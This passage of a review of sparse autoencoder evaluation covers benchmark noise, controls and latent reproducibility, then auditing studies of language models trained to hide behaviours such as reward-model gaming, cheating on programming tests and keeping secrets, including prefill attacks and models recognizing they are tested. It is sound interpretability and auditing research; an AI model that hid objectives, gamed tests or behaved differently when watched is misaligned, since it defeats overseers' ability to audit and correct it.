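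| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1.00 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

The frozen row suggests that editing depends on learned directions, although they infer that it depends little on them because editing scores barely fell as the limit tightened from 0.80 to 0.95. Removing the last bit of freedom lowered the editing score by 0.12, more than twice as much as all the earlier tightening, and lowered explained variance by 0.26, so a decoder that is only slightly free to learn evidently learns something useful.

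Probing and automated interpretability scores show no such pattern, because both tests use only the latents' values, not the decoder directions. Both decoder controls have a freely trained encoder, so their good results on these two tests are unsurprising. The frozen encoder is the relevant control for these tests, and it did clearly worse on both.

SAEs with random encoder weights reached a one-latent probing accuracy of 0.64, well above the 0.5 expected from guessing. Korznikov and colleagues explain that among tens of thousands of latents, some will correlate with almost any concept by chance. On this evidence, 0.64 is a better baseline than 0.5 for a trained SAE's accuracy of 0.72, so only about 0.08 can be attributed to what the encoder has learned.

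Even the frozen decoder in the first table was only partly random, because its directions came from a distribution with the same covariance as real activations. They therefore tended to lie along the directions in which activations vary most, which raised explained variance from 0.43 to 0.57.

The experiments are therefore weaker evidence against SAEs than the near-ties suggest, and Korznikov and colleagues say they are criticizing the evaluations, not SAEs in general. Their advice is still sound. Anyone who proposes a new SAE design should train all three controls alongside it, use several seeds where possible, and report the gap between the SAE and the controls separately for each score.

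### Noise in repeated tests

Chanin audited six of SAEBench's evaluations, counting the original sparse probing and sae-probes separately. He co-wrote SAEBench, so he is partly criticizing his own work. He also co-wrote SynthSAEBench, the artificial data he uses as one standard for judging the evaluations.

His simplest test was to run each evaluation five times on the same Gemma Scope SAE, which had 65,000 latents at layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B. Only the random seed changed, so any spread in the scores had to come from the evaluation.

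If one run has a standard deviation of $s$, the difference between two runs has a standard deviation of $s\sqrt{2}$. To be 95 percent confident that two SAEs differ, one needs a gap of about 2.78 times that. The multiplier would be 1.96 if $s$ were known exactly, but five runs give only a rough estimate of it. The smallest reliable difference between two single runs is then:

$$|\Delta|^* = 2.78 \times s\sqrt{2} \approx 3.93\,s$$

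| Score | Mean | Standard deviation | Smallest reliable difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| sae-probes, one latent | 0.763 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.800 | 0.002 | 0.008 |
| Sparse probing, one latent | 0.722 | 0.009 | 0.035 |
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.852 | 0.003 | 0.012 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.839 | 0.004 | 0.016 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.706 | 0.001 | 0.004 |
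| RAVEL, cause only | 0.676 | 0.019 | 0.075 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.174 | 0.008 | 0.031 |
| TPP, 50 latents | 0.094 | 0.021 | 0.083 |

TPP is less reliable with fewer latents. With 10 latents, it averaged 0.025 with a standard deviation of 0.010. By the same formula, the smallest reliable difference is 0.039, which is larger than the average score.

The thresholds also help interpret the frozen-SAE results. The frozen decoder scored 0.03 below the trained SAE on one-latent probing, a gap that could be noise if it came from two single runs. Korznikov and colleagues averaged over three seeds, which reduces the noise, but the trained SAE's score still had a standard deviation of 0.026.

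Sae-probes is steadier than the original sparse probing mainly because it covers many more datasets. It also uses cross-validation to choose the strength of the probe's regularization, a penalty on large weights. In automated interpretability, the random choice of latents causes only part of the noise. When Chanin tested the same 1,000 latents every time, the standard deviation halved on this SAE but hardly changed on three others, so the language models that write and judge the descriptions must also contribute.

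The noise levels were broadly similar on SAEs for GPT-2 and Llama 3.1 8B, though standard deviations differed by up to about a factor of two. Chanin recommends treating his thresholds as rules of thumb.

### Why RAVEL's average is steady

RAVEL's average varies far less than its two parts. On the 65,000-latent SAE, the cause score had a standard deviation of 0.019 and the isolation score 0.018, but their average had only 0.001. For two quantities with standard deviations $\sigma_c$ and $\sigma_i$ and correlation $\rho$, the variance of the average is:

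$$\sigma_{\text{avg}}^2 = \tfrac{1}{4}\left(\sigma_c^2 + \sigma_i^2 + 2\rho\,\sigma_c\sigma_i\right)$$

If the two scores varied independently, their average would have a standard deviation of about 0.013. A standard deviation of 0.001 requires a correlation close to −1, so that when one score rises, the other falls by almost the same amount. For a Gemma Scope SAE with 16,000 latents, the published figures imply a correlation of about −0.85.

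The learned mask is the likely reason. In one run, training may produce a mask that replaces many latents, so the edit changes the country more often but also disturbs the language more often. In another run, it may produce a smaller mask that does both less often. The average is nearly the same in both cases.

A gap of 0.01 in the average between two SAEs is therefore probably real, but a gap of 0.05 in the cause score from single runs isn't. This is a problem for anyone who needs edits with few side effects, because they need good isolation, which takes several runs to measure well.

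### Scores that fall during training

To see whether scores rise as an SAE learns, Chanin trained two BatchTopK and two Matryoshka SAEs on 1.5 billion tokens each, with 50 or 100 active latents, and tested them at 28 points during training. Scores for reconstruction, both kinds of probing and automated interpretability improved, as did the average RAVEL score, but SCR and TPP scores often got worse.

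The TPP score rose in all four SAEs when the test ablated up to 10 latents, but fell in all four when it ablated 50 or more. SCR also fell in all four with 50 or more latents. Even with 10, which Chanin treats as the standard setting, SCR fell in both BatchTopK SAEs. The larger of these two drops was 0.065 per billion tokens, or about 0.09 over the run, which is three times the smallest reliable difference for SCR.

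The drop in SCR could be accurate if training spreads a concept over more latents as the SAE learns finer distinctions, because ablating 10 of them would then remove less of the concept. But SCR would then be measuring how concentrated a concept is, and a researcher who used it to judge quality would prefer the less trained SAE. This explanation is also hard to apply to tests that ablate 500 latents, where the scores fell too.

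### Agreement with known features

To check the scores against known features, Chanin trained 35 SAEs on SynthSAEBench, covering five designs at seven L0 levels. He then built artificial versions of sparse probing, SCR and TPP that used questions such as "is feature 1,347 firing?" instead of labelled texts. He couldn't include automated interpretability and RAVEL because they need real language.

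The table gives rank correlations between each score and the two measures of true quality, GT-MCC for the latents' directions and GT-F1 for when they fire. Chanin counts a score as sound if it correlates with either one. The combined features are concepts such as "feature 17 and feature 1,098 both fire".

| Score | Latents used | Correlation with GT-MCC | Correlation with GT-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
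| Sparse probing, single features | 1 | 0.70 | 0.31 |
| Sparse probing, single features | 16 | 0.49 | −0.22 |
| Sparse probing, combined features | 16 | 0.87 | 0.51 |
| SCR | 10 | 0.65 | 0.41 |
| SCR | 500 | −0.64 | −0.42 |
| TPP | 10 | −0.03 | −0.69 |
| TPP | 500 | 0.60 | −0.49 |

Sparse probing did best, but it can't separate good SAEs once they all score near the maximum. With 16 latents, probing detected single features with more than 99 percent accuracy in nearly every trained SAE, while the SAEs' GT-MCC ranged from 0.56 to 0.79.

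With 10 latents, TPP scores tracked SAE quality on the wrong features. The SAEs had only 4,096 latents for 16,384 features, so Chanin assumed that they would learn roughly the 4,096 most common ones. A good score should track quality on those features but not on the rest. TPP's correlation with quality was −0.03 on the features the SAEs should have learned and 0.42 on the others.

SCR with 10 latents did about as well here as one-latent probing, even though Chanin advises against using it. He bases that advice on two other results. When he changed how often features fire and how much their strength varies, SCR's correlation with GT-MCC ranged from 0.90 to −0.10. Each variation used only five SAEs, so the individual correlations are imprecise.

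More seriously, SCR with 10 latents ranked what he calls a perfect oracle below 11 of the 35 trained SAEs. The oracle is an artificial SAE whose decoder contains the 4,096 most common true features and whose encoder returns their exact values. It may have ranked low because SCR ablates a fixed number of latents. In the oracle, the unwanted signal occupies one or two latents, so eight or nine of the ten ablated latents belong to other features. The same ablation would remove less of the other features from an SAE that spread the signal over ten latents. Whatever the cause, improving an SAE's SCR score could move it further from the true features.

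### Shuffled and fully random SAEs

Chanin also damaged a real SAE, the Gemma Scope one with 16,000 latents. In one version, he shuffled the decoder, so every latent fired as before but added some other latent's direction to the reconstruction. In another, he replaced all the weights with random ones and set a threshold that kept L0 at about 125. Unlike the frozen SAEs, neither version was trained further. The tests were smaller than usual, so the figures can be compared only with each other.

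| Score | Original SAE | Shuffled decoder | Random weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse probing, five latents | 0.858 | 0.857 | 0.744 |
| sae-probes, five latents | 0.881 | 0.881 | 0.745 |
| Automated interpretability | 0.790 | 0.790 | 0.694 |
| SCR, 10 latents | 0.208 | −0.002 | −0.002 |
| TPP, 10 latents | 0.046 | 0.004 | 0.002 |
| RAVEL, average | 0.697 | 0.290 | 0.291 |

Shuffling the decoder had no effect on probing or automated interpretability scores, since neither evaluation uses it. Even reliable scores on these evaluations therefore can't show whether a latent is useful for editing or steering. Someone choosing an SAE for those purposes needs at least one score that depends on the decoder.

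SCR and TPP both depend on the decoder. SCR's drop is clear, but TPP's is less certain because the original SAE's score had a standard deviation of 0.029 over three runs. RAVEL's drop is large because SAEBench leaves out the reconstruction error in this test, so a shuffled decoder feeds the language model a scrambled activation and the model can hardly answer any question about Paris. The resulting score of 0.29 is well below the 0.5 for doing nothing. RAVEL can detect a broken reconstruction, but the frozen-decoder SAE of Korznikov and colleagues is a harder control because it had learned to reconstruct activations.

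The random SAE scores 0.694 on automated interpretability, close to the 0.71 that a judge can get on SAEBench's test by always answering "no". The score does separate latents that have learned something from those that have not. The near-tie in the frozen-SAE experiments came from controls whose encoders could still learn.

The random SAE's probing score of 0.744 is easier to misread, because someone who expected a useless SAE to score 0.5 could mistake the random SAE for a weak but working one. The real SAE scores 0.11 higher than this random baseline.

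### Telling similar SAEs apart

To find out whether the scores can detect a small change in design, Chanin trained four versions of a Matryoshka SAE that differed only in how many nested subsets each training step used, from one to four. He trained each version from three random seeds and tested it repeatedly during training. For each of 34 scores, he then split the variance into three parts and calculated the share due to the version:

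$$\text{share} = \frac{V_{\text{version}}}{V_{\text{version}} + V_{\text{seed}} + V_{\text{checkpoint}}}$$

$V_{\text{seed}}$ is the variance between training seeds within a version, and $V_{\text{checkpoint}}$ is the variance between tests of the same SAE during training. In simulations with pure noise, the share exceeded 0.20 in fewer than one in a thousand trials, so Chanin used 0.20 as the threshold for a reliable difference.

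Seven scores passed. Three measure reconstruction in slightly different ways, and a fourth, which he groups with them, is the fraction of latents that ever fire. The other three were sae-probes with one latent (0.27), sae-probes with five latents (0.25) and RAVEL's average (0.25). For the original sparse probing with one latent, the version accounted for 5 percent of the variance and the training seed for 71 percent, so if a researcher trained each version only once, differences in that score would mostly reflect the seed.

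The smallest reliable differences come from retesting a single SAE, so they don't include this source of noise. A gap of 0.04 on one-latent probing may be a real difference between two particular SAEs, yet it may disappear when someone retrains both designs.

This argument assumes that the four versions differ in quality, but nobody knows whether they do. If they don't, the 27 scores that failed to separate them were right. The best version also varied among the seven scores that did separate them. Reconstruction was best with one nested subset in all three seeds, while sae-probes with five latents was best with two subsets.

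The evaluations distinguished the four SAEs that differed in design and L0 better than the four similar versions. Different scores ranked the first group fairly consistently, with an average rank correlation of 0.44, compared with 0.08 for the second group. Among the scores that don't measure reconstruction, sae-probes separated the first group most clearly.

### What remains of the Matryoshka lead

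Matryoshka SAEs came first on five SAEBench evaluations. Chanin's advice would rule out two of them, SCR and TPP, leaving absorption, sparse probing and RAVEL.

The lead on absorption is the strongest, but the design exists to reduce absorption, and nobody has audited the absorption score for noise.

The lead on sparse probing has the weakest support. SAEBench used the original version of the test with one latent. All the designs scored within a narrow range on it, and the results depend heavily on the training seed. A lead that recurs at several values of L0 is better evidence than a single comparison, but repeating the test with sae-probes would settle the question.

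RAVEL falls in between. Its average score barely changes when the same SAE is retested, so even a lead of 0.01 is unlikely to come from evaluation noise. But the RAVEL score of Korznikov and colleagues' trained BatchTopK SAE had a standard deviation of 0.049 across three seeds, and a soft-frozen control matched the trained SAE.

SynthSAEBench offers uncertain independent support. Matryoshka SAEs also came first there on both measures of true quality, but they came last when Korznikov and colleagues ran four designs on the same artificial data with their own training settings. At an L0 of 20, Matryoshka's latents had an average similarity of 0.31 to the true features, compared with 0.64 for TopK. The score was somewhat different, so these numbers aren't directly comparable with the earlier ones, but the reversed order suggests that the result depends on how well each design is tuned.

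The remaining case for Matryoshka SAEs is that they reduce absorption and probably do somewhat better on RAVEL, although their reconstruction is slightly worse. This is a good reason to use one when latents for general concepts need to fire on every instance of those concepts, but it isn't evidence that Matryoshka SAEs are better overall.

### Limits of the audit

Chanin's results on training and ranking all come from one layer of Gemma-2-2B, and only the repeated tests cover other models. He trained the four SAEs of different designs from one seed each. He used three seeds for the Matryoshka versions, the fewest that allow the variance to be split, so the exact shares are rough. The artificial data come from one family of settings, which he helped choose.

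Chanin's recommendation of sae-probes also needs a caveat, because the text-length shortcut that Kantamneni and colleagues found in this collection would produce the same high score on every run and so would never show up as noise. He acknowledges that a score can pass all his checks and still be wrong about a real language model, because its datasets may have hidden biases.

### Whether the same latents come back

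If an SAE finds concepts that the language model uses, retraining it from a different seed should find the same ones. Chanin reports that when Paulo and Belrose tried this in another 2025 paper, only about 30 percent of latents recurred.

*Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders* (Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues, 2026) compared SAEs trained on 5, 25 or 50 million tokens with a reference SAE trained on 500 million. An algorithm paired each SAE's latents one to one with the reference SAE's, once by encoder weights and once by decoder directions. A latent had the same counterpart if both pairings agreed, and was a strict match if both cosine similarities also exceeded 0.7. The results below are for Gemma-2-2B.

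| Design | Training tokens | Same counterpart | Strict match |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 5 million | 76% | 28% |
| ReLU | 25 million | 83% | 41% |
| ReLU | 50 million | 85% | 47% |
| BatchTopK | 5 million | 67% | 2% |
| BatchTopK | 25 million | 80% | 17% |
| BatchTopK | 50 million | 83% | 29% |

The looser standard is of little use. In one pair with moderate similarity, the small-data latent fired on medical topics such as cancer, while its counterpart in the reference SAE fired on mathematical expressions and code.

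These percentages don't measure what happens with a new seed, and they may well be too high as a guide to it. Two of the three example pairs that Ghosh and colleagues publish have the same index number in both SAEs, such as latent 1507 in each. With more than 16,000 latents, this would be very unlikely unless both SAEs started from the same random weights. A shared start makes latents more alike. Korznikov and colleagues found that most decoder directions in a JumpReLU SAE were still close to their starting values after 5 percent of training, when explained variance had already reached 0.80, compared with a final value of 0.86.

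With 5 million tokens, only 2 percent of the BatchTopK SAE's latents strictly matched the reference, yet its SAEBench scores for reconstruction, one-latent probing and TPP were close to the reference's. Interpretability, absorption and RAVEL scores rose or fell with more data, depending on the SAE's settings. Two SAEs can therefore score similarly on most of the suite with largely different latents, and a good score is little evidence that a particular latent would appear again.

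Some latents that fail to recur may be accidents of training, while others may be one of several equally good ways to divide up the same information, much as a map can mark positions by north and east or by northeast and northwest. Ghosh and colleagues cite 2026 work by Gerasimov and colleagues that favours the second explanation. Seed-dependent latents in that work contributed little to reconstruction or prediction, and they clustered in small subspaces that did recur. If this holds generally, the information in an SAE is more stable than its individual latents.

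Whether another SAE would contain the same latent matters more for some uses than for others. A company that uses one latent to flag harmful requests can keep its SAE and test the latent on labelled examples, so it doesn't need the latent to appear in other SAEs. Someone who edits activations can likewise test the effect of each edit.

Reproducibility matters much more when the latent is the finding. If a researcher reports that a model has a concept of flattery because an SAE contains a latent for it, they should check that the latent reappears when the SAE is trained with other seeds, or confirm the concept by a method that doesn't involve the SAE. A missing latent is even weaker evidence about which concepts the model has, since another training run might produce it. Ghosh and colleagues recommend explicit reproducibility checks for any claim about individual latents, but none of SAEBench's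 eight evaluations includes one.

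## Finding unknown concepts and hidden behaviours

In discovery, the analyst does not know which concept to look for. A bank might notice that its chatbot gives some customers worse advice and want to know what in their messages causes this. It can't train a probe for the cause, because it has no labelled examples. With an SAE, it can list the latents that fire more often on the badly answered messages and read their descriptions to find possible causes.

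The concept a researcher is looking for may be an ordinary one. *Position* points out that a researcher can understand surprise without knowing that surprising headlines get more clicks.

### Why discovery might suit SAEs

The argument that Kenny Peng, Rajiv Movva and colleagues make in *Position* has five premises:

1. The tasks on which SAEs have lost (detection, steering and unlearning) all start from a concept that someone has already named.
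2. Other methods, such as probes and prompts, can go straight to a named concept.
3. The tasks on which SAEs have done well ask for the concept as the answer.
4. SAEs suit these tasks because they reduce an endless range of possible concepts to a list that is short enough to search and precise enough to be informative.
5. Once the search has produced a concept, people can check it without the SAE, so an unreliable latent does less harm than it would in detection or steering.

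If all five hold, the negative and positive results don't conflict.

A 2025 study by Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic illustrates why units need to be precise. A model wrote a couplet whose first line ended in "grab it" and whose second ended in "rabbit". A unit for "rabbit" was already active at the end of the first line, which suggested that the model had planned the rhyme. A unit that fired on all animals would have left this unclear. They then confirmed the plan by intervening on the model. The study used a close relative of SAEs, which *Position* counts as the same kind of tool.

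The first two premises fit most of the evidence on probing and steering. The fifth protects only partly against error, because checking removes false findings but can't recover missed ones. If absorption or a rare feature leaves the SAE without a usable latent for the cause of the bad advice, the analyst never sees that candidate and can't check it. The fourth premise is a comparison that needs testing, since a language model can also read the messages and propose candidates.

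### Generating hypotheses from text

The main evidence for the third premise comes from Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*. The same five researchers wrote both papers, so the leading example in *Position* is their own work. Their tool, HypotheSAEs, looks for concepts in a collection of texts that predict some outcome, such as clicks on a headline. It works in three steps:

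1. They train an SAE on text embeddings, vectors of 1,536 numbers that each summarize a whole text. The SAE needs only about a thousand latents because it has to cover only one collection.
2. They fit a regression that predicts the outcome from the latents, with a penalty strong enough that exactly 20 latents keep a weight above or below zero.
3. GPT-4o compares texts on which a latent fires strongly with texts on which it fires weakly, and describes the difference. Of three such descriptions, they keep the one that best separates strong from weak examples.

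Each description becomes a hypothesis, such as "headlines that mention being shocked get more clicks". A description is never a perfect match for its latent, so the hypothesis could fail even if the latent predicts the outcome well. Movva and colleagues prove a limit on this loss. Let $Z$ be 1 when the latent fires, $\hat{Z}$ be 1 when the text fits the description, and $Y$ be the outcome on a scale from 0 to 1. The separation $S$ is the difference in average outcome between texts with and without the property:

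$$S(Z) = \big|\,\mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 1] - \mathbb{E}[Y \mid Z = 0]\,\big|$$

$$|S(\hat{Z}) - S(Z)| \;\le\; \frac{1 - \min(\text{recall},\, \text{precision})}{\min(\Pr[\hat{Z} = 0],\, \Pr[Z = 0])}$$

Precision is how often the latent fires on texts that fit the description, and recall is how often a text fits when the latent fires. Suppose a latent fires on 5 percent of texts and has a separation of 0.16. If precision and recall are both 0.95, the description's separation is lower by at most 0.05 / 0.95 = 0.05, so it is at least 0.11. If both are 0.80, the possible loss is 0.21, which exceeds the latent's separation, so the theorem guarantees nothing. Descriptions of ordinary quality therefore still need testing on new data.

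For that test, GPT-4o-mini marked which held-out texts matched each description. Movva and colleagues then fitted a regression on all 20 descriptions at once and counted those with a statistically significant effect, using a strict threshold of 0.0025 because they were testing 20. This stage does not use the latents. The costs in the table are for the speeches.

| Method | Source of candidates | Headlines | Restaurant reviews | Speeches in Congress | Total out of 60 | Cost |
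|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | SAE latents | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | Units of a network trained to predict the outcome | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | Clusters of similar texts | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | A language model that reads labelled examples | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

HypotheSAEs clearly outperformed serious competitors, and some of its findings were new. An earlier study of the same speeches had listed 300 phrases typical of one party or the other. Counts of those phrases predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Adding 33 significant hypotheses from a longer HypotheSAEs run raised the AUC to 0.74, and 28 of the 33 remained significant when the phrase counts were included.

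However, counting significant hypotheses somewhat overstates how well the method works. Three of the 15 hypotheses for restaurant reviews are near-variants of "the staff were rude", and HypoGeniC's hypotheses together predicted the ratings slightly better. One of the 15 for Congress, about economic growth, has a separation of just 0.01. Another is that speeches with the phrase "I ask unanimous consent" tend to be Republican. This is true, but probably because Republicans controlled both chambers at the time and handled routine business. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) addresses this kind of problem by letting the researcher name factors to control for when selecting latents.

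HypotheSAEs also shows that an SAE can be useful even if its concepts don't match anything a language model uses internally to write or answer questions. For this purpose, the concepts need to be varied and describable.

### A language model as the rival

Another discovery task, called model diffing, is to find how two language models differ in behaviour. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) does this by running a third model with an SAE over both models' responses and looking for latents that fire more often on one set. It reports, for example, that Grok-4 asked users for more context more often than GPT-5 did, by 45.6 points. The paper's abstract describes the approach as cheaper and more reliable than using language models alone.

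Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues (2026), in *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing*, tested this against a better baseline. In their version, a language model lists the differences between each pair of responses, a program groups similar differences into clusters, and a language model summarizes each cluster as a hypothesis. They gave both methods the same 1,000 real user prompts and checked the hypotheses on 500 others. A judge decided for each prompt whether the behaviour appeared and, if so, whether the hypothesis named the right model. This gives two scores:

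$$\text{frequency} = \frac{\text{prompts where the behaviour appears}}{\text{all prompts}}, \qquad \text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{prompts where the hypothesis names the right model}}{\text{prompts where the behaviour appears}}$$

Earlier work used the difference in frequency between the two models, which confuses how often a behaviour appears with how reliably it indicates one model. A behaviour that appears on 3.4 percent of prompts, always in the predicted model, gives a difference of 3.4 points. So does one that appears on every prompt, in the predicted model 51.7 percent of the time. The first could be rare but dangerous, while the second indicates the model only slightly better than chance.

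The two methods' hypotheses did about equally well on frequency, accuracy and how interesting other language models rated them, but they differed in style. When a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began to use more tables, the baseline reported that it "uses tables to present organized and structured information", while the SAE method reported an increase in pipe and hyphen characters. In a Qwen model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, both methods found the harmful advice, but only the baseline noticed that the average response had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

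Neither method found a third model's hidden trait, an assumption that its user was a woman. Kempf and colleagues later established that this assumption almost never showed in the model's responses to these prompts. Someone with access to the model's activations might have found it, but this experiment ran the finished text through a different model and applied the SAE to that model's activations. The comparison therefore doesn't test whether looking inside a model gives SAEs an advantage.

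Other evidence is more favourable to SAEs. *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) tested whether hypotheses helped a judge distinguish earlier from later stages of a model's training. The hypotheses came from SAE latents, groups of latents, or a language model that summarized the data. The summarizer had the lowest share of hypotheses that significantly improved the judge's accuracy, at 21 percent. It is probably a weaker baseline than the clustering method of Kempf and colleagues, which may explain the different result. In probing, too, the SAEs' lead depended on how much effort went into the baseline.

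### Secrets planted in a model

Hidden behaviours in models are hard to study because nobody knows what there is to find. One solution is an auditing game, in which one group trains a model to have a hidden behaviour and another group investigates the model without knowing what the behaviour is. Marks, Treutlein and colleagues ran such a game in 2025 with a model whose hidden objective was to get high scores from the system that rated it. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of the four teams found the objective.

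SAEs were among the tools available, but Marks later wrote that semantic search, which finds passages by meaning instead of exact wording, was a good baseline. He took this mostly as a sign that people can understand a model's training data without interpretability more easily than he had thought. The game is therefore weaker evidence for SAEs than a list of successful teams suggests. An SAE should be more useful to an auditor who has the model's weights but not its training data, though many outside auditors have neither.

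Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Eliciting Secret Knowledge from Language Models*, replaced the human teams with a small language model as auditor. They trained three kinds of secret-keeping model:

- One gives hints about a secret word, such as "gold", but never says it.
- One obeys an instruction written in Base64, a simple text encoding, and won't reveal what the instruction was.
- One answers as if it knows the user's gender but denies knowing it.

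For the SAE method, they ranked latents by a score that favours strong but unusual firing. With $\bar{a}_f$ as the latent's average value on the chosen tokens and $d_f$ as the share of ordinary tokens on which it fires, the score is:

$$\text{score}(f) = \bar{a}_f \, \log\frac{1}{d_f}$$

A latent with an average activation of 8 that fires on half of all tokens scores 5.5. One with an average activation of 4 that fires on 1 percent of tokens scores 18.4, so the auditor sees it first.

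On ordinary prompts, the auditor was generally more successful with information from the SAE than with the conversation alone. As a control, Cywiński and colleagues gave the auditor the same kind of information from the original model, before it had learned any secret. This barely helped and sometimes misled the auditor, so the improvement came from the secret rather than the extra text.

But prefill attacks, which are much simpler, worked better when the auditor could question the model directly. In these attacks, the auditor writes the opening of the model's reply, such as "My secret is:", and lets the model continue. They succeeded more than 90 percent of the time on the gender and Base64 models. Among methods that use the model's internals, lists of related tokens helped more than descriptions of SAE latents. All methods largely failed on direct questions about the secret word, perhaps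 because a model can refuse such a question without representing the word internally.

These tests were easy for SAEs in two ways. The auditor knew what kind of secret to look for, and for gender it had only two options. Also, in an earlier draft, the training data for the word and gender models contained little besides the secret. This left traces throughout the activations, which made methods that read activations look unrealistically good. Cywiński and colleagues corrected this by mixing in ten times as much unrelated conversation.

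### AuditBench

The most extensive test so far is AuditBench, which has 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B. They cover 14 behaviours, including flattery, a preference for Russia's interests and cheating on programming tests. Sheshadri and colleagues instilled each behaviour through either example conversations or documents describing it. They then used two methods to train the models not to disclose the behaviour.

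The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5. It can always chat with the target model, and each condition adds one other tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it must name up to ten possible hidden behaviours, and it succeeds if any of them is right. The investigator makes 16 attempts at every model with each tool.

With chat alone, the agent succeeded 35.5 percent of the time. The three best tools used a second language model to write many varied prompts, then ran them on the target and returned the results. The success rate rose to 51.6 percent with prefilled replies, 53.2 percent when the target wrote the user's side of a conversation, and 58.0 percent when it continued plain text. SAEs helped little on any type of target.

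In one case, SAEs helped the agent investigate models that were sceptical of AI regulation but not of regulation in general. On one version of these models, the agent found this scepticism in 1 of 16 attempts with chat alone. With an SAE, it saw latents for AI governance and criticism of government, asked about AI policy, and succeeded in 8. But it succeeded in 14 with a tool that answers questions about activations in plain language, and in 15 with each of two of the prompting tools.

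In one failed investigation, of a model that cheated on programming tests, the SAE produced latents about the format of competitive programming problems. These were a good clue, but the agent asked generic questions about puzzles and code and missed the cheating. Sheshadri and colleagues use the term "tool-to-agent gap" for cases where a tool provides relevant evidence but the investigator doesn't turn it into the right hypothesis. A more capable investigator might do better with the same latents.

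The SAE tool also had disadvantages. It showed latents from 50 generic prompts, so a latent for a behaviour limited to particular situations might not have fired on any of them. Goodfire had also trained the SAE on the ordinary Llama model, before the hidden behaviours were added. However, narrow fine-tuning may leave clearer traces than a fault that develops over long training, which would make these models easier to audit with methods that read activations. On the models hardest to audit, no tool improved on chat by more than 2.1 percentage points.

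*Position* predicts that SAEs should do well on AuditBench, because the investigator doesn't know the concept. The AuditBench results are therefore evidence against the simple division into known and unknown concepts. SAEs have a stronger record of finding patterns in thousands of labelled texts than of finding one unusual behaviour in a model that anyone can prompt.

### What Anthropic reports using SAEs for

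Developers have also begun to use SAEs to examine new models before release. In its 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, which reports the model's safety tests, Anthropic says it "experimented" with several methods, including SAE latents, as practical tools for investigating the model's behaviour.

According to *White-Box Interpretability*, a third party's summary of the card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic trained an SAE on a layer about two-thirds of the way through the model and used gradients to estimate which latents influenced a given action. The latents had labels such as "strategic manipulation", "security bypass" and "avoiding suspicion". In the later card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic concludes from its interpretability analyses in general that Mythos 5 sometimes knows that an action is a transgression while carrying it out.

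Investigators have good reason to use such tools to check whether a model represents its own behaviour as breaking a rule, because its written output may not reveal this. But these accounts describe how one developer used SAEs and don't compare the findings with what investigators would have concluded from transcripts or probes. A latent's label is also weak evidence of what a model represents about its own behaviour, because a latent that fires on texts about stealth could fire because the model is concealing something or because its input describes concealment.

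### Proxy tasks or basic research

Neel Nanda, who leads the interpretability team at Google DeepMind, thinks researchers should settle such questions with practical tests. Nanda (2025) says in *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability* that his team spent the first half of 2024 improving SAEs' scores for reconstructing activations in an interpretable way, but that he learned little from it. The team made more progress once it asked what people could do with an SAE. It found SAEs "pretty great" for suggesting unexpected explanations, but worse than probes and steering vectors for known concepts.

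His method begins with a goal that matters for safety, such as making a model believe that it is not being tested. Researchers then choose a proxy task that they can measure on today's models and that should track progress towards the goal. His best example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which seemed perfectly behaved because it recognized the tests. Researchers needed neither an SAE nor a full account of the model to correct for this. They took the difference in activations between prompts about being tested and prompts about talking to a real user, and subtracted it from the model's activations. The model then stopped treating the tests as tests, so they could measure its behaviour again.

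Nanda's team explores freely for about two weeks, then looks for an objective task to check whether it has found anything true and useful.

The case for basic research is that proxy tasks can miss what makes a technique valuable. For example, some researchers hoped that SAEs would produce a complete list of a model's concepts, which they could use to confirm that nothing dangerous was present. Testing whether SAEs help find one planted secret doesn't measure progress towards such a list. Smith and colleagues, from Nanda's team, respond that current SAEs are far from producing one and that a model may have no single true set of concepts.

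In the Alignment Forum discussion of the DeepMind results, one participant agreed that questioning a model often explains its behaviour well enough today, but thought this might not last. If future models hide more, tasks on current models will underestimate how useful it is to examine a model's internals. Marks, by contrast, doubts that detailed and exhaustive interpretability is worth much more than a rough version, so he thinks rough interpretability should already be useful if interpretability is ever going to be.

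Marks disagrees with Nanda about which tasks to choose. He attributes only about 35 percent of interpretability's expected value to finding problems that nobody anticipated, and more to cases where people know the problem but can't collect data that isolates it. For example, a model might answer with what it believes or with what people believe, and these answers match whenever people are right. If researchers have reliable answers only to questions that people get right, labelled data can't show which the model is doing, but examining the model's concepts might. Another participant doubted that such cases would be common if researchers put real effort into making the data.

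Marks's own best example has become less convincing. SHIFT removed gender bias from a classifier without labels for gender, but Marks acknowledges that deleting gendered words also does well on that task. He still holds that few other methods could solve harder cases of the problem. A proxy task could test that claim, so on this point he objects more to Nanda's choice of tasks than to proxy tasks in general. The argument about completeness is harder to test this way, and anyone who accepts it has to fund SAE research for a long time without a clear sign of whether it is working.

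### Requirements for a reusable discovery benchmark

A benchmark for discovery needs answers that the investigator can't already know. People can play an auditing game only once, because afterwards they know the secret. Software agents can start afresh, but Sheshadri and colleagues have published their models and training data, so future agents may learn the 14 behaviours from them. The benchmark's organizers would need to keep some behaviours private and replace them from time to time. They would also need to check, as Cywiński and colleagues did, that training a model to keep a secret hasn't made the secret artificially easy to read from its activations.

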